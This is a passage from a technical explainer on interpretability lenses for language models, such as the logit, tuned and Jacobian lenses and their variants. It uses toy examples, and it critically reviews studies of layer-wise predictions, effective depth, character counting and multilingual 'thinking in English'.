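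### The Jacobian lens

The tuned lens learns which middle states go with which outputs. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is instead based on how a small change to a middle state affects what happens later in the model. Anthropic researchers introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

Take one prompt and add a small vector δ to the residual stream after layer ℓ at position t. Attention can carry the change to later positions in the text, though not to earlier ones. At position t′, the final residual stream changes by approximately

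[∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t)] δ

The expression in brackets is the Jacobian for these two positions. It is a square matrix, and the entry in row i and column j gives the change in entry i of the final vector per unit change in entry j of the middle vector. The J-lens uses the average

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t) over prompts, positions t, and all t′ ≥ t

and its readout is

J-lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

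The lens direction for a token is its row of the matrix W_U J_ℓ, apart from the learned scale in the normalization.

If the later layers did not respond to h_ℓ, changing h_ℓ would affect only the final state at the same position. J_ℓ would then be a constant times the identity matrix. The normalization removes that constant, so the J-lens would be the same as the logit lens.

Gurnee and colleagues average the Jacobian over many prompts because a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes a general tendency to say a word with the particular use of that word's concept in one context. Strengthening *Mars* inside the model might make *red* more likely on the planet prompt and *war* more likely in a text about Roman gods. If it also makes the word *Mars* itself more likely in most texts, the average keeps that effect and dilutes the others. The top of a J-lens readout therefore lists words that the state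 would tend to make the model say, now or later, across many contexts.

Averaging can also remove something that the model uses on every prompt. Suppose the answer depends on the product s × b, where b is 1 or −1 and the context sets s to 1 or −1 equally often. The derivative with respect to b is 1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half, so its average is zero. The J-lens would not show b, even though changing the sign of b would reverse the answer every time.

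Multiplying J_ℓ by the whole state h_ℓ is a further approximation, because a derivative describes small changes and h_ℓ is not small. The J-lens gives what the state would contribute if the later layers responded in proportion to it, at their average rate. Unlike the tuned lens, it has no constant term for what those layers add regardless of the state.

### Computing the average

Gurnee and colleagues computed J_ℓ from 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, drawn from text similar to the model's training data. They used backpropagation, the method that computes derivatives when a network is trained. Each backward pass starts from one entry of the final vector and gives one row of the Jacobian for every earlier layer. A model of width 4,096 needs 4,096 passes per sequence, although many can run in parallel.

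A 128-token sequence contains 8,256 pairs of positions with t′ at or after t. The published procedure covers them all in one pass by summing the chosen entry over all final positions before backpropagating. Summing instead of averaging changes only the scale of J_ℓ, provided all sequences have the same length and all pairs count equally.

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens ends at the second-to-last layer by default. Including the last layer sometimes made the readouts noisier, possibly because that layer specializes in adjusting the probabilities of the next token.

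Another choice is whether to include the effect of a small change in the state on attention weights. Such a change can alter both the content that attention heads move and the weights that determine which positions they take it from. A frozen-attention version of the lens ignores the effect on the weights by blocking derivatives through the queries and keys, the vectors the model uses to compute them. In tests on Sonnet 4.5, ablating the lens directions from this version sometimes had larger effects, but the versions mostly behaved alike.

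The choice of target positions seems to matter more. Some versions count only the effect on the current position, which makes them more like the logit lens. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher whom Anthropic invited to comment, points out in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* (2026) that these versions beat the logit lens only slightly on the paper's tests. In Nanda's example, a sentence about Michael Jordan, a model retrieves *basketball* at the name, where it is unlikely to be the next word but may well be useful later. A lens that counts effects on later positions is more likely to find it there.

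### The two lenses on a network with a spare copy

The three-number network with state (a, 0, b) shows the difference between the two lenses exactly. Layer 2 adds −a + b to the first coordinate, so the answer depends on b, while the logit lens reads a. The Jacobian from the middle state to the final state is

| | Change per unit of a | Change per unit of the second coordinate | Change per unit of b |
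|---|---|---|---|
| **First final coordinate** | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Second final coordinate** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Third final coordinate** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The top left entry is zero because a adds 1 through the skip connection and −1 through layer 2. The row of W_U for *yes* is (1, 0, 0), which picks out the top row of the Jacobian. The J-lens direction for *yes* is therefore (0, 0, 1), with a weight of 0 on a and 1 on b. Layer 2 is linear, so the Jacobian is the same on every input and averaging does not change it.

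The tuned lens computes the logit of *yes* as w₁a + w₂b plus a constant. Since a always equals b in training, any weights that add up to 1, with a constant of zero, reproduce the model's output exactly. Weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1) therefore give the same training error, and more text of the same kind would not change that. If training starts from the identity matrix, the error is already zero, so the weights stay at (1, 0) and the tuned lens uses only a. A penalty on squared weights would favour (0.5, 0.5).

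| State after layer 1 | Logit lens | Tuned lens, started from the identity | J-lens | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| (−1, 0, −1) | no | no | no | no |
| (−1, 0, 1) | no | no | yes | yes |
| (1, 0, −1) | yes | yes | no | no |

In the other version of the network, layer 2 adds nothing, so the Jacobian is the identity matrix and the J-lens reads a, which is what that network uses. The two networks have the same activations on ordinary data, but their J-lenses differ because derivatives depend on layer 2's weights and so describe how layer 2 would respond if a changed and b did not. On Joshi and colleagues' ladder of claims, fitting a J-lens amounts to making a very large number of very small interventions, but applying the fitted lens to a new prompt is still an observation.

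If layer 2 computes its update as ReLU(b − a) − ReLU(a − b), both ReLUs receive exactly zero on ordinary data, and zero is where their slope jumps. PyTorch, the most widely used software for neural networks, takes the slope at that point to be zero. The Jacobian it computes would therefore leave out layer 2's response and equal the identity matrix, so the J-lens would read a. Trained networks will rarely land exactly on such a point, but a derivative always leaves out whatever happens beyond the immediate neighbourhood of a state.

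### Predicting the output and influencing it

Nanda uses this local character to explain why the J-lens finds intermediate concepts that regression-based lenses miss. When the model is representing basketball, regression gives the best prediction of the final layer, which includes related concepts that later layers compute from basketball. The Jacobian describes which outputs would become more likely if the model represented basketball very slightly more strongly. A change that small does not trigger the later computation, so the related concepts do not appear in the readout.

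Suppose, for example, that a state has two coordinates, one for *Mars* and one for *red*. The middle state is (1, 0) if the model has identified the planet and (0, 0) otherwise. A later layer adds 2 to the *red* coordinate if the *Mars* coordinate exceeds 0.5. The final state on the planet prompt is then (1, 2), and the model answers *red*.

A lens trained to predict the output learns that a *Mars* value of 1 leads to a *red* value of 2, so its top word for the middle state is *red*. The J-lens gives *Mars* because its Jacobian is the identity. When the *Mars* coordinate is 0 or 1, a small change to it doesn't cross the threshold, so the derivative for *red* is zero. Gurnee and colleagues saw the same contrast on the planet prompt, where the tuned lens gave *red* from 38 percent of Sonnet 4.5's depth onwards.

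The same example shows a limit of J-lens readouts. This network uses *Mars* to find *red*, but the Jacobian does not reflect this. *Mars* ranks first because strengthening its direction makes the word *Mars* more likely. A J-lens readout is therefore evidence of how a state tends to influence what the model says, but it does not establish that later layers use the planet to look up the colour.

The J-lens predicts the model's output poorly because it isn't designed for prediction. Gurnee and colleagues compared each lens's readout at every layer with Sonnet 4.5's final output. The tuned lens was closest at every depth, and through most of the network the J-lens was further away than even the logit lens. They regard this as an advantage of the J-lens. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats a similar result as a failure. With a J-lens fitted to 150 sequences,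 the correct answer ranked 11,184th at the first layer and reached single digits only at the last layer tested. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers. Poor next-token prediction is weak evidence against the J-lens, which has no constant term and counts effects on all later positions. But the post also reports that the J-lens lost on a task it should win according to its own theory, which is stronger evidence against it.

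Good predictions can also be misleading. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity, and that removing its constant vector made its readout almost the same as the logit lens's. The constant does not depend on the prompt, so the better predictions at these depths gave no information about what the state contained. The same check would be worth making on the models in the 2023 study before taking their lower perplexity as a sign of earlier knowledge.

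### When regression and derivatives agree

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the inputs to a smooth function follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the function's average derivative equals the slope of the best-fitting straight line found by regression.

For example, the function x³ has derivative 3x². When x is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the average derivative and the regression slope are both 3. If x is instead always 1 or −1, the average derivative is still 3, but the regression slope is 1 because x³ equals x at both points.

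Yan and colleagues apply the result to the function that maps a middle state to the average final state at the current and later positions. They interpret the J-lens as approximating the best linear prediction of that average. The theorem excludes cases in which one coordinate exactly determines another, so it does not cover the (a, 0, b) network. If a and b differed by a little random noise, regression with enough data would also find weights of 0 and 1. The threshold example breaks the other condition, since the *Mars* coordinate takes only two values. Nanda's contrast therefore depends on activations being far from Gaussian, or on concepts that almost always occur together. Both seem plausible for a model that represents most concepts only occasionally.

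On Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that the error from the function's curvature and the error from non-Gaussian activations both decreased towards the output. They use this to explain why early J-lens readouts are often uninterpretable. The explanation is reasonable but incomplete, because these errors are distances between vectors or matrices, and a prediction can be far from the final state and still rank the right tokens first.

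The paper also measures each pair of positions by the squared size of its Jacobian to find which pairs dominate the average. A small minority account for most of the total squared size. Some of these pairs, the "short horizons" of the title, lie on or near the diagonal, where t′ is close to t, and mainly concern the next few tokens. The others, the "sparse concepts", involve particular positions that affect many later ones or are affected by many earlier ones.

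Mazaheri's rescaling argument implies that the concentration within a layer does not depend on how the network is parameterized. Yan and colleagues also report that the total size falls with depth, but rescaling the network could reverse that trend.

To make use of this concentration, Yan and colleagues built the J-lens from only the 10 to 20 percent of positions with the largest values, and it found the correct intermediate concepts significantly more often. They also tried to separate the two patterns by keeping only the diagonal pairs or removing them, but this did not work because changes that strengthened one ability tended to strengthen the other.

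### The R-lens and the J++ lens

The R-lens changes the derivatives that go into the average. The Hugging Face collection *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* gives the recipe. The model runs exactly as before, but the backward pass treats certain quantities as constants, which programmers call stopping the gradient. The rules come from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method for dividing a network's output among its inputs. They apply to three operations:

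- Lengthening a vector doesn't change the output of RMSNorm, so the ordinary derivative along the vector's own direction is zero. The R-lens holds the divisor constant, which lets that direction count.
- SiLU, an activation function in many feed-forward blocks, multiplies its input z by sigmoid(z), a number between 0 and 1. At z = −2 the output is about −0.24. The ordinary slope there is −0.09, and slope times input gives +0.18, which has the wrong sign. Holding the sigmoid constant gives a slope of 0.12 and the correct product of −0.24.
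- Many feed-forward blocks multiply two intermediate values together. If the values are 3 and 4, the product is 12. The derivatives are 4 and 3, and multiplying each by its own input and adding gives 4 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 24. The R-lens halves both derivatives to avoid counting the product twice.

After each modification, multiplying the slope by the input gives the operation's actual output. This suits a lens, which multiplies its matrix by a whole state rather than a small change in the state. Discrepancies in ordinary derivatives can build up over many layers, and the main measured benefit of the R-lens is cleaner readouts in early layers. But the modified matrix no longer describes the effect of a small change. An R-lens readout shows how a particular rule attributes the output to the state, so whether it reflects the model's causal behaviour needs separate testing.

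Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, address the averaging instead. The J-lens gives equal weight to every source position, including some with very noisy derivatives. The J++ lens sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster, and combines them with learned weights:

J_ℓ = w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + …

In practice the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readouts. The method also uses the R-lens's modified derivatives and filters out spurious tokens afterwards. It starts from many clusters, but the finished lens has one matrix per layer, which it applies to every state at that layer. In early results it recovered intermediate concepts more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens.

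Selecting clusters this way requires a standard for what counts as a good readout. A lens chosen because it produces sensible words will tend to produce them on new prompts too, but that alone does not show that the model computes with those words.

### Concepts longer than one token

All the lenses described so far score single tokens, so they can show *black* but not *black hole*. Combining the directions of the individual tokens is a poor solution. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, point out that an average would give *black hole* and *hole black* the same direction.

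Gurnee and colleagues propose a template lens for a list of about 12,700 common words. For each word w, Claude writes short passages that lead naturally up to w and stop just before it. The researchers run the model on these passages and average its states at the last position. They then compute

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

where μ_w is the average for w, μ is the average for the other words, Σ is the covariance of the states, and λ is a small number that keeps the inversion stable. Subtracting μ removes what all the passages have in common. Multiplying by the inverse covariance gives less weight to directions in which states vary widely anyway.

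If the activations were Gaussian, t_w would approximate a J-lens direction, by the same theorem that Yan and colleagues use. But the template lens is built only from which states precede which words, so in the (a, 0, b) network it would give a and b equal weight, because they predict *yes* equally well. Gurnee and colleagues found that, like the tuned lens, it sometimes shows the answer too early and misses the intermediate concept. It also needs a few hundred runs of the model for each word.

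Their oracle lens does not need a fixed list. One auxiliary model learns to turn a phrase into a template direction. A second is trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for proposing phrases whose directions add up to something close to a given activation. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the proposed phrases accounted for 31 percent of the variance in activations, after rescaling to even out their directions. At a line of faulty code just before a function's return statement, the phrases included "delete keys while iterating", which describes the bug. Such phrases are far more informative than a list of single tokens, but producing them requires training two more models.

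Gong and colleagues' Concept Lens needs less preparation. It takes high-ranking tokens from a J-lens or R-lens readout as possible beginnings of phrases, and the model completes them into candidate phrases given the original prompt. To score a candidate, the method inserts it into a fixed prompt with an instruction to remember the concept, followed by the statement that the capital of France is Paris. The model's states over that unrelated statement, minus their usual values, give a direction for the concept. The score measures how closely this direction matches the original state after both pass through the lens.

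Gong and colleagues tested whether these directions preserve a concept's identity by splitting each of 500 single-token words in two, such as *airport* into *air* and *port*. In five models, the direction derived from the pieces matched the whole word's J-lens direction at least 98 percent of the time, rather than that of any of the other 499 words.

A candidate phrase may come largely from the prompt and only a little from the state being examined. Given the prompt and the correct first token, the models completed the intended concept in 89.9 percent of cases. The scoring step doesn't account for how readily the model produced each candidate, so the method's reliability depends on whether that step rejects phrases that fit the prompt but not the state.

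### One map for every context

The guide *the logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) uses "lens" for almost anything that turns activations into a somewhat interpretable output, usually a distribution over tokens. The versions described here are narrower. At a given layer, each applies the same linear or affine map, or the same direction for each word or phrase, at every position in every prompt. If the model represents a concept in one direction in some contexts and in the opposite direction in others, as with s × b, no single map of this kind will read it correctly in both.

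A fitted map also depends on the text used to fit it. *Sparse Readout Prism* finds that lenses fitted on English text and lenses fitted on Chinese text decode the same hidden state into different languages. A researcher asking which language a model works in could therefore get either answer by choosing the fitting data. The paper proposes a check that needs no text and instead breaks the unembedding matrix into a set of features. The same feature was dominant under both lenses on 77 of 80 prompts.

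A lens can only output items from its vocabulary, which may consist of tokens, a list of words or short generated phrases. It will still produce a ranked list for a state that holds only the length of a line of text, or some quantity that no language has a word for.

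## What readouts show from layer to layer

### Early guesses in GPT-2

Researchers first used the logit lens to see how a model's prediction changes from layer to layer. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist applied it to the largest GPT-2 as the model read part of the GPT-3 paper's abstract. The lowest layers sometimes gave nonsense. Higher up, the top tokens were often wrong but of the right kind, such as the right part of speech, and they improved with depth. After "an aut", an early guess was *oreceptor* (making *autoreceptor*), which later layers replaced with the correct *oregressive*. The readouts converged on GPT-2's own prediction, even when it was wrong. After "175", for example, the top token changed from *million* to a comma, although the abstract continues with *billion*.

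By the middle layers, GPT-2's final choice of token was usually near the top of the list, but the input token had disappeared from the top after the first layer. nostalgebraist interpreted this as GPT-2 immediately converting its input into a prediction instead of keeping the input, but weakened the claim in an addendum. Input tokens often kept ranks in the hundreds or thousands, which is high for a vocabulary of 50,257. Some kept much higher ranks than others, and the ranks differed widely even among three commas in the same passage.

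One prompt tested whether GPT-2 could copy a rare word. It begins "Sometimes, when people say plasma", explains that they mean a state of matter, and continues "Other times, when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicted *plasma*, but the word ranked poorly in the readout until the last few layers, where it reached the top. This surprised nostalgebraist, because the repetition is obvious in the prompt.

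GPT-2 may copy the word in a late layer, or it may copy it earlier and hold it in a form that the unembedding matrix does not map to the word. The readout can't distinguish these cases, since it only shows that the copying is complete by the depth at which *plasma* appears. At the word's first occurrence, *plasma* kept an unusually good rank through the layers, and nostalgebraist suggested that early layers preserve rare tokens so that later positions can copy them. The tokens *G* and *PT* did not fit this idea, because their ranks fell much further even though they were just as new to the passage when they first occurred.

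### Guessing and refining

nostalgebraist's overall picture was of a model that forms a guess early and then refines it. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, tested this picture on GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They cut passages from English Wikipedia at random points and recorded the tuned lens's top token at every layer. They also sorted each model's vocabulary by how often the tokens occur in Wikipedia. The ten most frequent tokens, which include *the*, account for about a quarter of the text.

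At the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, one of those ten tokens was the top prediction more than 75 percent of the time, compared with about 33 percent at the output. About 80 percent of these early predictions had changed by the last layer. When the first layer's top token was not among the thousand most frequent, it changed almost every time. Gupta and colleagues conclude that models begin with statistical guesses. A layer with little context predicts best by favoring common words, and later layers replace them with words that suit the context.

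The result depends heavily on the lens. When the same researchers switched to the logit lens, rare tokens dominated the early layers' readouts, and the ten most frequent tokens were a minority. They attribute this to the logit lens's failure to decode early states. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, nearly all are outside the thousand most frequent, so a list in roughly arbitrary order will usually have a rare token at the top.

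That is a good reason to distrust the logit lens here, but the tuned lens can also mislead. If an early state held nothing that helped to predict the output, training would push the lens towards the one distribution with the lowest average KL divergence, which is the average of the model's final outputs. The lens's constant vector would produce this distribution, with a common word on top at every position. The preference for common words could therefore come from the lens rather than the model.

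Gupta and colleagues checked for this kind of bias in two ways. First, they found that the tuned lens gave frequent tokens about the same average probability at early layers as the model did at its output. A lens reading an empty state would also pass this check, for the reason just given. Second, they retrained the lens for Pythia 6.9B with the contribution of *the* to the training loss cut by a factor of 1,000, and *the* was still the second most common top token in early layers. This is better evidence, but it isn't conclusive, because the rows of the unembedding matrix for common words may point in similar directions. If they do, training on *a* and *of* would also raise the probability of *the*.

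The early states still carry some information about the next word. *The* makes up 4 to 5 percent of the text, so a lens that always printed it would match the model's final choice perhaps one time in ten or twenty. The common words that the lens ranked first at Pythia's first layer matched that choice about one time in five. The extra accuracy probably comes from the current token, which is often enough to predict a common next word. Removing the lens's constant vector, as Gurnee and colleagues did for Claude Sonnet 4.5, could show how much the state contributes. Until that is done, it is fair to call the readout a "guess", but the word may not describe anything the model computes. The same bias towards frequent words also affects studies that score a hidden concept by its rank.

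### Depth and difficulty

Gupta and colleagues also recorded the first layer at which the tuned lens ranked the model's final prediction highest. In Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which have 32 layers each, this happened around layer 5 for determiners such as *the* and closer to layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. For one-token answers to factual questions, it happened at about layer 15 in Pythia and layer 20 in Llama. For three-token answers such as *New York City*, it happened in Pythia at about layer 27 for the first token, layer 20 for the second and layer 12 for the third. The researchers conclude that models use more of their layers for harder predictions.

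For determiners, the lens's bias toward common words offers a simpler explanation. If a lens prints *the* at early layers whatever the context, the answer will seem to be settled early whenever it is *the*. Gupta and colleagues also counted from the last time a token enters the top of the list and found a similar pattern. That doesn't remove the problem, because a default token that turns out to be right can stay at the top. The problem affects the three-token answers less. *City* is not one of the most common words, and it is easy to predict after *New York*.

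In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) worked mainly with Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and used ten grade-school mathematics problems for most measurements. Around the middle of the network, the logit lens's predictions began to move closer to the model's final output, with lower KL divergence and more overlap between their top five tokens. At about the same depth, layers started to add less to the residual stream relative to its size. What they added tended to strengthen the existing vector, whereas many earlier layers had partly cancelled it.

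The KL divergence has to reach zero by the last layer, so the informative part of the curve is where it starts to fall. Csordás and colleagues interpret that starting point as showing that the second half of the network refines a prediction the first half has largely worked out. But the curves would look much the same if the middle layers already held the finished answer in different coordinates and the later layers only converted it to the coordinates the unembedding matrix uses.

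The researchers therefore also skipped layers one at a time. Skipping a layer in the second half changed the current prediction about as much as skipping an earlier layer, but it had little effect on what later layers computed and hardly any on predictions for later tokens. So the layers in the second half matter to the output but mostly do not build on one another, which counts against a long chain of reasoning there. The result does not distinguish refinement from conversion, since either would mainly affect the current token.

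Csordás and colleagues tested whether models use later layers for harder problems. They averaged the layer numbers, weighting each by how strongly that layer influenced later computation. The average did not rise with the difficulty of competition mathematics problems or with the number of facts a question required the model to combine. They used 20 examples at each level, so they could have missed a small shift.

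This is compatible with the findings of Gupta and colleagues, because one analysis measures the depth at which an answer becomes readable and the other measures the depth of the layers that affect the result. A determiner that tops the list at layer 5 still passes through 27 more layers, any of which could change it. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) extends the second kind of analysis to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including versions trained for reasoning. It confirms that these models under-use their later layers, and leaves better-validated measures of depth to future research.

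### Character counting

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a task on which later layers seem to worsen a model's guess rather than refine it. The prompts ask how many times a letter occurs in a word, such as *p* in *apple*, and the correct count is always 1, 2 or 3. Models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, mostly did little better than the 33 percent expected from random guessing. The basic Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered 1, while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly over the three numbers.

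Yet linear probes trained on the state at the word's last token could recover the correct count. On words outside their training data, they did so more than 80 percent of the time at most layers, whether or not the model went on to answer correctly. At the end of the prompt, where the model has to produce its answer, the probes' accuracy for Qwen2.5-3B fell below 80 percent.

Datta and colleagues then applied the logit lens to about 100 prompts that the model had answered wrongly. At each depth, they measured how much more probability the lens gave to the model's eventual answer than to the correct count. In Qwen2.5-3B, this gap grew by about 4 percentage points in the feed-forward block of the second-to-last layer, 9 in the attention block of the last layer and 8 in its feed-forward block. In Llama 3.2 3B, almost all of the late growth, about 7.5 points, came from the last feed-forward block.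 They call these components a "negative circuit" that suppresses the correct answer.

The growing gap is weaker evidence for suppression than it seems. The model got these prompts wrong, so its final answer must end up more probable than the correct count, and a gap must appear at some layer. The gap can also grow while the correct count becomes more probable. If the wrong answer's probability rises from 0.15 to 0.55 and the correct count's from 0.10 to 0.30, the gap grows from 0.05 to 0.25 even though the correct count's probability triples.

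Something like this may have happened, judging by the reported numbers. According to Datta and colleagues, Qwen's last layer raised the probability of its habitual answer, 1, by about 30 points, while the gap between that answer and the correct count grew by only 17. If both averages cover the same prompts, the probability of the correct count also rose by about 13 points in that layer. In Llama, the corresponding figures are about 7 and 7.7, so the probability of the correct count barely changed.

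The correct count also comes from a trained probe, mostly at a different position in the text, so it may never have been a leading candidate in the logit lens's list. The observations could also have a simpler explanation, that information about the letters reaches the end of the prompt only weakly and the last layers default to a habitual answer. Activation patching gave some support for suppression, since one late attention head in Qwen made the correct answer less likely when it received the activation from a prompt with that answer. A more direct test would be to ablate the last feed-forward block and check whether the model then counts better.

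### English words inside Llama 2

Researchers have also used readouts to debate whether multilingual models work in English internally. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) studied Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, whose training text was 89.7 percent English and 0.13 percent Chinese. When the smallest model translated the French word *fleur* into Chinese, it correctly answered 花, but the logit lens gave *flower* in the middle layers, even though neither the prompt nor the answer contained an English word.

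To measure how common this is, the researchers needed prompts with one obvious next token that clearly belonged to one language. They collected 139 Chinese words that are single tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary and have single-token English translations. The models had to produce these words in three tasks: translating from German, French or Russian after four worked examples, repeating a Chinese word, and filling a gap in a Chinese sentence. At each layer, the researchers compared the probabilities of the Chinese word and its English translation. They repeated the experiments with German, French and Russian as the output language.

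In the translation and gap-filling tasks, neither word had any noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word then rose sharply, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the end. For translation into Chinese, the 70-billion-parameter model went through three phases:

| Layers | Entropy of the readout | Token energy | More probable word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | neither |
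| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low | rises to about 30% | Chinese |

Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread, and an even spread over all 32,000 tokens would give about 15 bits. Token energy measures how far a state points in directions that matter for the scores. Its square is

(average squared cosine between the state and the rows of W_U) / (average squared cosine among the rows themselves)

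where the cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A low value means that most of the state lies where the logit lens can't see it.

Wendler and colleagues suggest that Llama 2's middle layers represent concepts that belong to no language, and that these lie closer to English tokens than to Chinese ones because the model was trained on so much English. They point out that the low token energy leaves plenty of room for content other than words. They prefer this account to the more obvious one, in which the model translates the problem into English, solves it there and translates the answer at the end.

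A small example, adapted from their sketch, shows why the readout fits both accounts. Suppose a state has one coordinate for the concept of a flower and one for language, with negative values for English and positive values for Chinese. The row of W_U for *flower* is (1, −0.5) and the row for 花 is (0.8, 1). A middle state of (3, 0) contains the concept and nothing about language. Its logits are 3 for *flower* and 2.4 for 花, so the English word ranks first. If a later layer adds 1 to the language coordinate, the logits become 2.5 and 3.4, and the Chinese word ranks first.

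If the model had really switched to English, the middle state might have been (3, −1), with logits of 3.5 and 1.4, and *flower* would again have come first. The token energy doesn't distinguish between the accounts either, because a state can contain an English word along with much other information. The readout does show that the right concept is decodable well before the right Chinese word.

Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because it is trained to match the model's final output. That output is Chinese here, so the lens would learn to turn an English-looking middle state into a Chinese prediction.

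### Do English tokens simply score higher?

A token's logit is the product of the state's length, the length of the token's row in W_U, and the cosine between the state and that row. The state's length is the same for all tokens at a given layer, so a token with a longer row gets a larger logit for the same positive cosine. In Llama 2, Wendler and colleagues measured an average row length of 1.52 with a standard deviation of 0.23. A row one standard deviation longer than average therefore raises a logit of 10 to about 11.5, which multiplies the token's odds by about 4.5. If English words tended to have longer rows than Chinese ones, they could rank first for that reason alone.

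Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Confusion Gate*, examined row lengths in several newer models while studying why chatbots sometimes slip into the wrong language. They calculated what share of each language group's tokens had rows among the longest 5 percent of all rows. With no bias, that share would be 5 percent for every group.

| Model | Chinese and Japanese | Latin script | Other languages |
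|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.38% | 5.95% | 1.34% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.94% | 5.04% | 2.40% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.74% | 4.61% | 0.14% |

Long rows are rare among the less common languages, so the concern is realistic for them. It is less convincing for Chinese, because the difference is small in Llama 3.1, and in Qwen3 Chinese and Japanese are overrepresented among the longest rows. The Latin-script group also combines English with French and German, so these figures can't explain a preference for English over French. Llama 2 was not measured.

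A general advantage for English tokens would not explain why the lens gives the *right* English word and puts most of the probability on a few tokens. It also doesn't easily explain why the Chinese word rose alongside the English one in the Chinese repetition task. But row length is only one way to favour English. In the example with *flower*, the rows also differ in direction, and a longer concept component was enough to put the English word first.

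A further bias comes from which words have their own token. All of the Chinese test words were single tokens, compared with 55 percent of the French, 43 percent of the German and 13 percent of the Russian. In the repetition task, languages with more single-token words followed the English-first pattern less closely. A concept whose Russian name isn't a single token may show up under its English name partly because the English name is one. This can't be the whole explanation, since English also came first when the models translated into Chinese, where every test word had its own token.

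### Open-ended text and other models

A model that must produce one particular noun may not behave as it does in ordinary writing. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) had four larger models write freely in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, and checked whether each word's English equivalent appeared in the logit lens's readouts across the layers. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote in French about a boat on a lake, *eau*, *lac* and *soleil* appeared first as *water*, *lake* and *sun*, but *du* and *le* did not appear first in English.

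The same contrast held more widely in Llama and in Aya-23-35B, a Cohere model trained on 23 languages. Nouns and verbs often had an English precursor, while prepositions and determiners seldom did. For Mandarin, the share of words with an English precursor was 71 percent in Gemma 2 27B, 69 percent in Mixtral 8x22B, 55 percent in Llama and 41 percent in Aya. Schut and colleagues conclude that models use a representation space close to English to choose the words that carry meaning.

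The difference between kinds of word has other possible causes. Gupta and colleagues found that determiners reach the top of a readout very early, which would leave few layers in which an English equivalent could appear first. Grammatical words also match up poorly across languages. For example, *du* has no single English equivalent. Checking every layer gives an English equivalent dozens of chances to appear, so a search for equivalents in a third language would be a useful control. The researchers did mark words spelled the same in both languages, such as *water* in Dutch, because a readout can't show which language they belong to.

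Schut and colleagues went beyond observation by steering the models towards chosen topics. When the models were writing in a language other than English, steering directions computed from English sentences worked better than directions computed from that language. They take this as evidence against a universal concept space, in which directions from any language should work equally well. This result is less of a problem for Wendler and colleagues, whose concept space leans towards English and so might well respond best to English directions.

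Training on more languages changes the readouts. Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025), in *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, compared Aya-23-8B with Llama 3.1 8B and a Llama 2 model adapted to Chinese, using word translation among 13 languages. When translating from English to Chinese, Aya's readouts at layers 20 to 27 gave noticeable probability to several languages, including Japanese, which was neither the source nor the target. Llama's readouts were mostly English until the end, and the Chinese-adapted model's were mostly Chinese.

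English still dominated in Aya, and Trinley and colleagues consider their hypothesis of several internal languages only partly confirmed. The word to be translated in this example is English, so an English readout may simply reflect the prompt, which makes the example a poorer test than translating from French to Chinese. The lens they describe also omits the final normalization, so the length of the state affects which languages pass their cut-off of 0.1.

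Other studies tie the language of the readout to training. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) reports mostly Japanese tokens in the early layers of a model trained to reason in Japanese, and many Chinese tokens in Qwen-3. It treats the logit lens as suggestive rather than causal evidence. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that models form shared representations even when no language dominates their training. Shared representations therefore don't require mostly English training data, although such data may still determine which words lie nearest to those representations.

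The English readouts are probably not just an artefact of the unembedding matrix, because Qian and Scherrer (*Language Defaults Before Content*, 2026) used activation patching in three models and could switch the output to English at earlier layers than to most other languages. One can test whether a model uses the English word that the lens shows by swapping English lens directions inside a Chinese prompt and checking whether the Chinese answer changes to match. A successful swap would not prove that the model works in English, because a language-neutral concept could lie along the same direction.

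## Tests against a known intermediate step

The debate about English in Llama 2 is hard to settle partly because nobody knows in advance what the middle layers should contain. For some prompts, such as "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun", we know which intermediate step to expect, so we can test each lens by checking whether *Mars* appears in its readouts.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues compared the logit lens, the tuned lens and the J-lens on six sets of such prompts. Each prompt requires the model to compute a known concept that isn't in the prompt and isn't the predicted output. Each concept is a single token, and the researchers looked for it at one chosen position in the text. The table gives an example of each kind. Some examples come from similar sets that the R-lens's developers wrote for open models.

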